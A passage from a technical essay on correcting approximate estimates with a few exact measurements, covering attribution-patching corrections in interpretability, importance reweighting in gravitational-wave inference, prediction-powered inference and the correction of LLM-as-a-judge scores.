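| 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

The average absolute error falls from 0.024 to 0.004, although nobody patched any of the five. Shifting every prediction by the same amount would have reduced the error little if half the residuals had been positive and half negative.

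Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDED-AP on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer, using 100 prompts for each of three tasks. They compared it with a baseline that used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. GUIDED-AP lowered the average error by 17% on indirect object identification, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. It had a lower error than the baseline on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. The reductions in average error were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

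The median worked better than the mean because a few neurons have very large residuals. With the same pilot measurements on indirect object identification, the median lowered the error by 17% and the mean by 5%.

These gains were improvements to estimates that were already good. On the Gemma neurons, the errors of uncorrected attribution patching added up to less than 2% of the total effect, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. GUIDED-AP is therefore more useful for estimating many small effects than for finding the largest ones.

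Rounding also matters at this scale. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with higher numerical precision in the last step, the gains on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%. They returned to between 16% and 25% when the 256 patches used the higher precision too.

The time the method saves depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. On indirect object identification, reducing the total error to 1% of the total effect took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer by patching only the largest estimates, but 2.1 seconds with GUIDED-AP. On subject–verb agreement, patching the 32 largest estimates was enough, so GUIDED-AP was slower. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

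### Learning from unrepresentative components

The 64 pilot patches may seem unnecessary, since the researcher is already patching the neurons with the largest estimates and could calculate a median residual from those. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the same 256 patches in total. The error rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On Gemma, relative to patching the largest estimates and shifting nothing, the errors were:

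| Task | No shift | Shift learned from the largest estimates | GUIDED-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The neurons with the largest estimates tend to have different residuals from the thousands of other neurons. In the five-neuron example, suppose the median residual among the largest estimates was −0.06. Shifting the estimates by this amount moves them in the right direction but too far, so the average error rises from 0.024 to 0.036. A shift $c$ improves an estimate with residual $e$ only if $c$ and $e$ have the same sign and $|c| < 2|e|$.

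The pilot needs to include neurons with small estimates because most of the neurons it corrects have small estimates. On Gemma, a simple random sample did about as well as the eight equal groups. Pilots of 32 or 64 neurons did better than pilots of 16, and increasing the size to 128 did not consistently improve results further.

### Corrections learned on earlier prompts

A component's residual may also be similar from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average residual, and added it to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts. This took no patches on the new prompts. The change in the error of the averages was:

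| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object identification | +5% | +52% |

The gains on factual completion were large, especially since only 13% to 18% of the heads had any exact measurements. The gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically clear. Across the six settings, using the measured effects as averages, without the estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the correction.

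The 52% increase probably comes from the choice of prompts for each head. On every calibration prompt, Zhang and colleagues patched the heads with the largest estimates, so most of a head's measurements came from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Suppose a head has a large estimate on a fifth of prompts and is patched only on those. If its residual is −0.5 on those prompts and +0.05 on the rest, its true average residual is $0.2\times(-0.5)+0.8\times0.05=-0.06$, but the measured average is −0.5. Adding −0.5 to the head's average estimate increases its error from 0.06 to 0.44.

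More patches chosen in the same way would make the correction more precise, but it would still be wrong. A researcher can still concentrate on the important heads, as long as they choose the prompts for each head at random. The same 1,600 patches would cover 100 heads on 16 random prompts each.

Zhang and colleagues also used the earlier prompts to learn which heads to patch on new ones. They compared this method, with 16 patches per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, to patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute. The learned choice lowered the error by 12% on indirect object identification in Qwen3-8B, but raised it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B and by 18% to 20% on factual completion in the two models. On factual completion, the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the largest errors, so learning which heads to patch could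 add little.

Where these methods help, they are worth using only in long analyses. The break-even points given earlier are 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting averages and 1,900 to 24,000 for choosing heads. For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, patching more of the heads with the largest estimates was better than learning in 108 of 120 comparisons of ways to choose heads, and learning was better in none.

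A common shift could also correct a learned predictor. Training on squared error already makes the average residual close to zero on familiar items, so a shift would help mainly on new kinds of items or on groups the predictor can't distinguish. In the earlier example of a language model and its fine-tuned copy, the predictions were 0.3 too high for the original and 0.3 too low for the copy. If residuals within each model have a standard deviation of 0.3, patching 20 random prompts in each would estimate each shift with a standard error of 0.07. Applying the shifts would restore the difference between the two models' averages, but not the differences between prompts.

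### Reweighting a predicted distribution

Predictors that return a probability distribution allow another kind of repair. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used it to correct a network that estimates the properties of two merging black holes from a gravitational-wave signal. The network provides a distribution $q(\theta|d)$ of plausible values $\theta$ given the data $d$. They draw many values from this distribution and give each one a weight:

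$$w_i=\frac{p(d|\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i|d)}.$$

The numerator, the likelihood multiplied by the prior, is proportional to the correct probability of $\theta_i$. The denominator is the probability the network assigned to $\theta_i$. Values the network made too rare therefore get large weights, and values it made too common get small ones.

Suppose a black hole has a mass of either 30 or 40 suns, and the network gives each a probability of one half. If the numerator of the weight is 1 for 30 suns and 3 for 40, dividing by one half gives weights of 2 and 6. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 give 30 suns, with a total weight of 1,000, and about 500 give 40 suns, with a total weight of 3,000. The draws of 40 suns then have $3{,}000/4{,}000=75\%$ of the total weight, which is the correct probability.

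The weights also show how good the network's distribution was. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

or 800 in this example, for an efficiency of 80%. If 999 draws had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size would be only 4, because a single draw would have half the total weight.

For the event GW151012, the network's estimates differed noticeably from those of a standard sampling method. Reweighting reduced the average difference between the two methods' distributions from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats. Across 42 events, 100,000 draws per event gave a median of about 10,900 effective draws (10.9% efficiency) with one model of the waves and 4,400 (4.4%) with a more detailed one. With the more detailed model, the corrected analysis took about 10 hours per event, compared with several months for standard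 sampling.

Very low efficiency exposed inputs that the network couldn't handle. It was about 0.001% for a recording with a burst of detector noise and no signal. Dax and colleagues also built an artificial recording that made a simpler version of the network return nearly the same distribution as for a real event. Efficiency was 0.006% on the artificial recording and 1.48% on the real one.

### What the weights can miss

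Reweighting can't restore values that the network never proposes. Suppose a region contains 10% of the correct probability, but the network assigns it only 0.001%. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of missing the region, and if the rest of the distribution is accurate, the efficiency will then look nearly perfect. In a sample of 100,000 draws, one is expected to come from the region. Its weight would be about 11,000 times that of each other draw, and the efficiency would fall to 0.1%.

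Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the average weight stabilises as the number of draws grows. The training loss also helps, because it heavily penalises a network for giving almost no probability to the correct value. The resulting distributions tend to be too wide, which lowers efficiency but leaves fewer gaps.

A result with low efficiency can still be useful, because the efficiency covers all 15 properties of the system together. If each property had an efficiency of 90% and the mismatches were independent, the overall efficiency would be $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. Dax and colleagues found events with low efficiency where the network's distribution for each single property was still accurate.

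The correction can also remove much of the time saved by amortization. According to *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), the LIGO–Virgo–KAGRA collaboration requires 5,000 effective draws for a reliable result. That takes 50,000 draws at 10% efficiency and 2.5 million at 0.2%. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports an efficiency of 0.2% in the worst case it tested. A million draws took 80 seconds, but weighting them took about 12 hours of processor time. Weighting made the result much more accurate, although the effective sample size was only about 2,000.

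*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) reported a median efficiency of 7% on 38 events. Efficiency was above 1% for 29 of them, and those analyses took between 3 and 90 minutes. The other nine could take up to 35 hours.

A researcher with many datasets can reserve the slow methods for those that need them. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, accept a network's answer if the dataset resembles the training data. Otherwise they reweight the draws and check whether a few extreme weights dominate. If so, they run a standard sampling method. They applied this to a model of decision-making with data from 15,000 people:

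| Step | Datasets tried | Datasets accepted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 15,000 | 13,498 | 1, after 85 for training |
| Reweighting | 1,502 | 827 | 47 |
| Standard sampling | 675 | 554 | 526 |

The whole procedure took 659 minutes, compared with an estimated 11,594 minutes for running the standard method on every dataset. It left 121 datasets without an acceptable answer. The first step checks only whether a dataset resembles the training data, so it can accept a poor answer for one that does. For more important work, Li, Vehtari and colleagues suggest reweighting every answer.

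### Quantities with no built-in check

Reweighting depends on being able to test a proposed answer without already having the correct one. A physicist can calculate the likelihood of any proposed pair of masses with one simulated signal, while finding the whole distribution by standard sampling can take millions of such calculations. Few measurements in interpretability have this advantage:

| Quantity | Check on a single item | What the check can miss |
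|---|---|---|
| Posterior distribution | Importance weights | Regions without any draws |
| Sparse code | Whether further optimization lowers the loss | Wrong directions in the dictionary |
| Shapley values | Whether they add up to the right total | Errors that cancel |
| Patching effect | Running the patch, which is the full measurement | – |
| Human rating | Asking people, which is the full measurement | – |

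Suppose a predictor returns an effect of 0.6 for an attention head. A researcher can't calculate the likelihood of that value from the network. The only direct test is to patch the head, which takes as much computation as measuring the effect without a predictor.

For Shapley values, the total is easy to check but shows little about the individual values. If two heads should each receive 0.5, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 also add up to 1. Many predictors, including FastSHAP, enforce the right total, so they pass this check even when their individual values are wrong. The predictor in *GRAIL* (2026), which explains the classification of time series such as heartbeat recordings, also keeps the right total.

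The least-squares loss for Shapley values is more informative, but its lowest possible value is usually above zero and unknown, so a loss of 0.3 could mean correct values for one input and poor values for another. The researcher can use the loss to compare two sets of values for the same input, or sample the remaining error as Witter and colleagues do.

Measuring a random sample of patching effects or human ratings can show how large the prediction errors usually are for one kind of item, but not how large the error is for a particular item. If a conclusion depends on the effect of one head on one prompt, the researcher should run that patch.

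## Estimating averages and effects when most values are predicted

Many research questions are about a whole population of items, such as what the average effect of the neurons in a layer is, or whether effects are larger for common tokens. To answer such a question from predictions, a researcher only needs to estimate how far the prediction errors shift the final answer, not the error on each item. They can get this estimate, with a margin of error, by running the full measurement on a random sample of items.

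### The prediction-powered average

Suppose a predictor supplies effects for 10,000 components, and the researcher patches a random 200 of them. The average of the 10,000 predictions is precise but may be wrong. The average of the 200 measurements is right on average but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j\in\text{sample}}\bigl(r(x_j)-p(x_j)\bigr).$$

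The first term is the mean prediction over all $N$ items, and the second is the mean residual over the $n$ measured ones. If the predictions average 0.50 and the measurements average 0.08 below their predictions, the estimate is 0.42.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the predictor is. In any population, the average measurement equals the average prediction plus the average residual, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average residual. For example, if a predictor returns 10 for every component and the 200 measurements average 0.42, the mean residual is −9.58 and the estimate is 10 − 9.58 = 0.42, the same as without a predictor.

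The predictor must not have been trained on the sampled items, though. If it was, and it has memorised their labels, its residuals on them are zero, so the correction is also zero, however wrong its predictions are on other items.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r-p)}{n}.$$

Take measurements with a variance of 1 and a calibrated linear predictor, meaning that items with a prediction of 2 have an average measurement of 2. If its correlation with the measurements is $\rho$, the predictions have a variance of $\rho^2$ and the residuals a variance of $1-\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate is $0.81/10{,}000+0.19/200=0.00103$, which gives a standard error of 0.032. Without a predictor, it would take $1/0.00103$, or about 970, measurements to do as well. For 200 measurements and 10,000 predictions,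 the results are:

| Correlation with the measurements | Standard error | Measurements needed without a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 0.071 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 0.051 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 536 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 970 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 1,730 |

A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 adds little. Even with unlimited predictions, the estimate would be only as precise as one based on 267 measurements.

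The formula treats the 10,000 items as a sample from a larger population, such as all the prompts a model might receive. If the researcher wants the average for only those 10,000, for example because they are all the neurons in a layer, the mean prediction has no sampling error. The first term then disappears, and the standard error at a correlation of 0.9 is 0.031.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets large enough to reveal the true answer. They counted the labelled examples needed to reject a false hypothesis, such as that no deforestation had occurred:

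| Question | Labels with predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are modified sites more common in disordered parts of proteins? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is median gene expression above a set level? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Does income affect private health insurance? | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Does income rise with age by more than a set amount? | 177 | 282 |

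The savings range from 15% to 60%. In every application, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value.

### Tuning the weight on the predictions

The basic estimate is unbiased even when the predictor is poor, but it can be less precise than an estimate from the measurements alone. If the predictions vary as much as the measurements and have a correlation of 0.3 with them, the residuals have $1+1-0.6=1.4$ times the variance of the measurements. The estimate from 200 measurements is then about as precise as one from 140 measurements without predictions.

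Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar r_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\bar p_{\text{all}}-\bar p_{\text{sample}}\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,p)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(p)}.$$

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. The predictions help correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the sampled items' predictions average 0.05 above the overall average prediction, the sample probably contains too many large effects, so the formula subtracts part of that 0.05 from the measured average. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 0.29, and the 200 measurements give about the same precision as 220 would without predictions.

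With enough measurements, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the measurements alone. But the researcher has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same small sample, which adds error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that if the values follow a bell curve, tuning helps only when the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 with 20 measurements and 0.07 with 200.

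Using the same items to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the average can also make the intervals too narrow. On the protein data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. Even so, the tuned intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The researcher can instead choose $\lambda$ on half of the sample, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 measurements, though it is still only 0.10 with 200.

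### Control variates and multifidelity Monte Carlo

These estimators were in use before they got their current name. Mani and colleagues point out that the basic version is the difference estimator from survey sampling, and that the tuned version is the generalised regression estimator, used in that field since the 1970s. Researchers who run simulations call the same technique control variates. A control variate is a quantity that varies with the one they want to estimate and whose average they already know. *Multilevel Surrogate-based Control Variates* (2023) uses emulators as control variates because they run fast enough to calculate the average of their outputs almost exactly.

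Multifidelity Monte Carlo extends the idea to several models that need different amounts of computation. The faster models may use a coarser grid, simpler physics or machine learning. Rex and Qian (2026), in *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators*, give formulas for dividing a computing budget among the models. According to *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026), the best division balances how much computation each model needs against how closely it correlates with the most accurate model.

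With one calibrated predictor, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$\frac Nn=\sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{w(1-\rho^2)}},$$

where $w$ is the cost of a prediction as a fraction of a full measurement. With $w=0.01$ and a correlation of 0.9, the researcher should make about 21 predictions per measurement. The earlier example used 50, and its 200 measurements and 10,000 predictions took 300 units of compute. Spending those units on 249 measurements and about 5,100 predictions would lower the standard error slightly, from 0.032 to 0.030. Spending them all on measurements would give 0.058.

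These figures do not include the compute needed to build the predictor. In the running example, building it takes 2,000 labels plus as much compute as 100 measurements, which brings the total to 2,400 units. Measuring 2,400 random items directly would give a standard error of 0.020, lower than the 0.032 obtained with the predictor. Training a new predictor to estimate a single average is therefore a poor use of compute if its training labels serve no other purpose.

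The labels used to train the predictor can also help estimate the average if they come from a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into parts, train a predictor on all parts but one, calculate residuals on the part left out, and repeat for each part. They found this consistently more powerful than reserving some labels for training and the rest for the correction. If each predictor still reaches a correlation of 0.9, the 2,000 labels and 10,000 items give a standard error of about 0.013. With five parts, the labels, training runs and predictions take about 3,000 units. Using those units only for labels would give a standard error of 0.018.

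Attribution patching estimates effects from gradients, so it doesn't require training a predictor. A researcher who wants a head's average effect over many prompts can use these estimates as predictions and patch the head on a random sample of the prompts.

### Shapley values as averages

The same correction works within a single input, and Witter and colleagues use it to estimate Shapley values. Each group of features is an item, the model's score for that group is the measurement, and the function fitted to the scores gives the prediction.

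With 40 model runs per feature, the decision-tree version had an average squared error 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP, which samples random orderings, and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of runs, so KernelSHAP would need roughly 6.5 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy.

The improvement depended on how well the trees fitted the model. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the most accurate earlier method for Shapley values, the squared error was about 280 times lower on one dataset and 1.5 times higher on another. For a wider family of values that includes Banzhaf values, the average squared error was 390 times lower than with the best earlier method. However, the models being explained in that comparison were all random forests, which decision trees can fit unusually well, so the improvement may be much smaller for neural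 networks.

Witter and colleagues also tested reusing training items. When they corrected the trees with the same groups used to fit them, the error was typically 1.8 times as large, but the calculation was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

### Regression slopes and group differences

The same correction works for a regression in which the predicted quantity is the outcome. The researcher fits the regression to the predictions for all items, fits it again to the residuals in the sample, and adds the two slopes.

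The earlier predictor that relied partly on token frequency gave predictions with a false slope of 0.30. The residuals have a slope of −0.30, so adding the two slopes gives zero on average. The researcher can make this correction without knowing why the predictor created the false slope. With 10,000 predictions and 200 measurements, the standard error of the sum is 0.046, compared with 0.071 for the slope estimated from the measurements alone.

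Adding slopes doesn't work if the predicted quantity is the explanatory variable. The slope is the covariance divided by that variable's variance, and prediction errors change both, so the researcher has to correct each separately. Miao, Miao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Assumption-Lean and Data-Adaptive Post-Prediction Inference* that using predicted outcomes without correction is likely to produce false positives. They offer another method, which adapts to the accuracy of the predictions.

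To compare groups, the researcher should correct each group's estimate separately. In the earlier example of a language model and its fine-tuned copy, the mean residual over both models is zero, so a shared correction would change nothing. Patching 100 random prompts in each model and correcting each model separately would recover the true difference of 0.60 on average, with a 95% margin of about 0.08. Angelopoulos and colleagues handled the protein question similarly, estimating the share of disordered sites separately for modified and unmodified sites.

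### Correcting automated judges

Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to use these methods, because they often use another language model as the judge instead of human graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 62.5% of all answers, which is 12.5 percentage points too high, yet with 10,000 answers the standard error of that figure is only 0.5 points. If people grade 200 other answers chosen at random, the corrected estimate is 50% on average, with a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 points from the human grades alone.

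A judge may also favour one model's style of writing. When comparing two models, researchers therefore need human grades for both.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the correction to search results. People label individual documents, but the score covers all the top results for a query, so the paper adapts the method to combine the two. The paper reports tests on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product.

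Few if any interpretability studies seem to use prediction-powered inference by name. The closest is probably Zhang and colleagues' correction of each head's average effect. The correction failed on one task, probably because they had not chosen the prompts for each head at random.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many measurements this method needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and warns that counting predictions as measurements leads to samples that are too small. With 10,000 predictions, an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 160 measurements if the correlation between predictions and measurements is 0.9, and about 600 if it is 0.5. Without a predictor, it requires about 785.

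### Choosing the sample

If the researcher measures some kinds of items more often than others, a simple average of the residuals can make the estimate worse. Suppose the researcher measures the 100 components with the largest predictions and a random 100 of the other 9,900. If the mean residual is −1 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, the simple average is −0.49. Weighting each group by its size gives

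$$\frac{100\times(-1)+9{,}900\times0.02}{10{,}000}=0.0098.$$

The original predictions were only about 0.01 too low on average, so the unweighted correction would have introduced an error of 0.5. Researchers can sample items unequally if they know the probability of choosing each item and weight the residuals accordingly. Angelopoulos and colleagues use similar weights when the measured items come from a different population, but the researcher must know how the two populations differ. Weighting cannot correct for a type of prompt that has no measurements.

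It is also better to spread the measurements over many prompts. In the earlier example of 20 heads on each of 10 prompts, a correlation of 0.3 between residuals on the same prompt would make the 200 measurements worth only about 30 independent ones.

**Rare groups need to be sampled separately.** A group that makes up 1% of the population will have two members on average in a random sample of 200, and none in 13% of such samples. The correction may then be accurate for the whole population but useless for that group.

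Large effects are often rare. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, 2.3% of components had effects above a threshold, but only 0.6% of predictions exceeded it. Measuring 200 randomly chosen components and using the results to correct the predicted share makes the estimate right on average. But its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, only slightly better than the 1.05 points from using the measurements alone.

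A few very large errors can make the margin of error misleading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 components have a residual of 20 and the rest have none. The average residual is 0.02, but about 82% of random samples of 200 will miss all ten components. The researcher would then calculate a correction of zero and see no sign that anything was missing. Measuring every component with a large prediction and sampling the rest helps if the ten have large predictions. Otherwise, only a larger random sample is likely to find them.

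An accurate corrected average does not show that any individual prediction is accurate. If half of the predictions are 1 too high and half are 1 too low, the mean residual is zero and the estimated average is right, even though every prediction is wrong.
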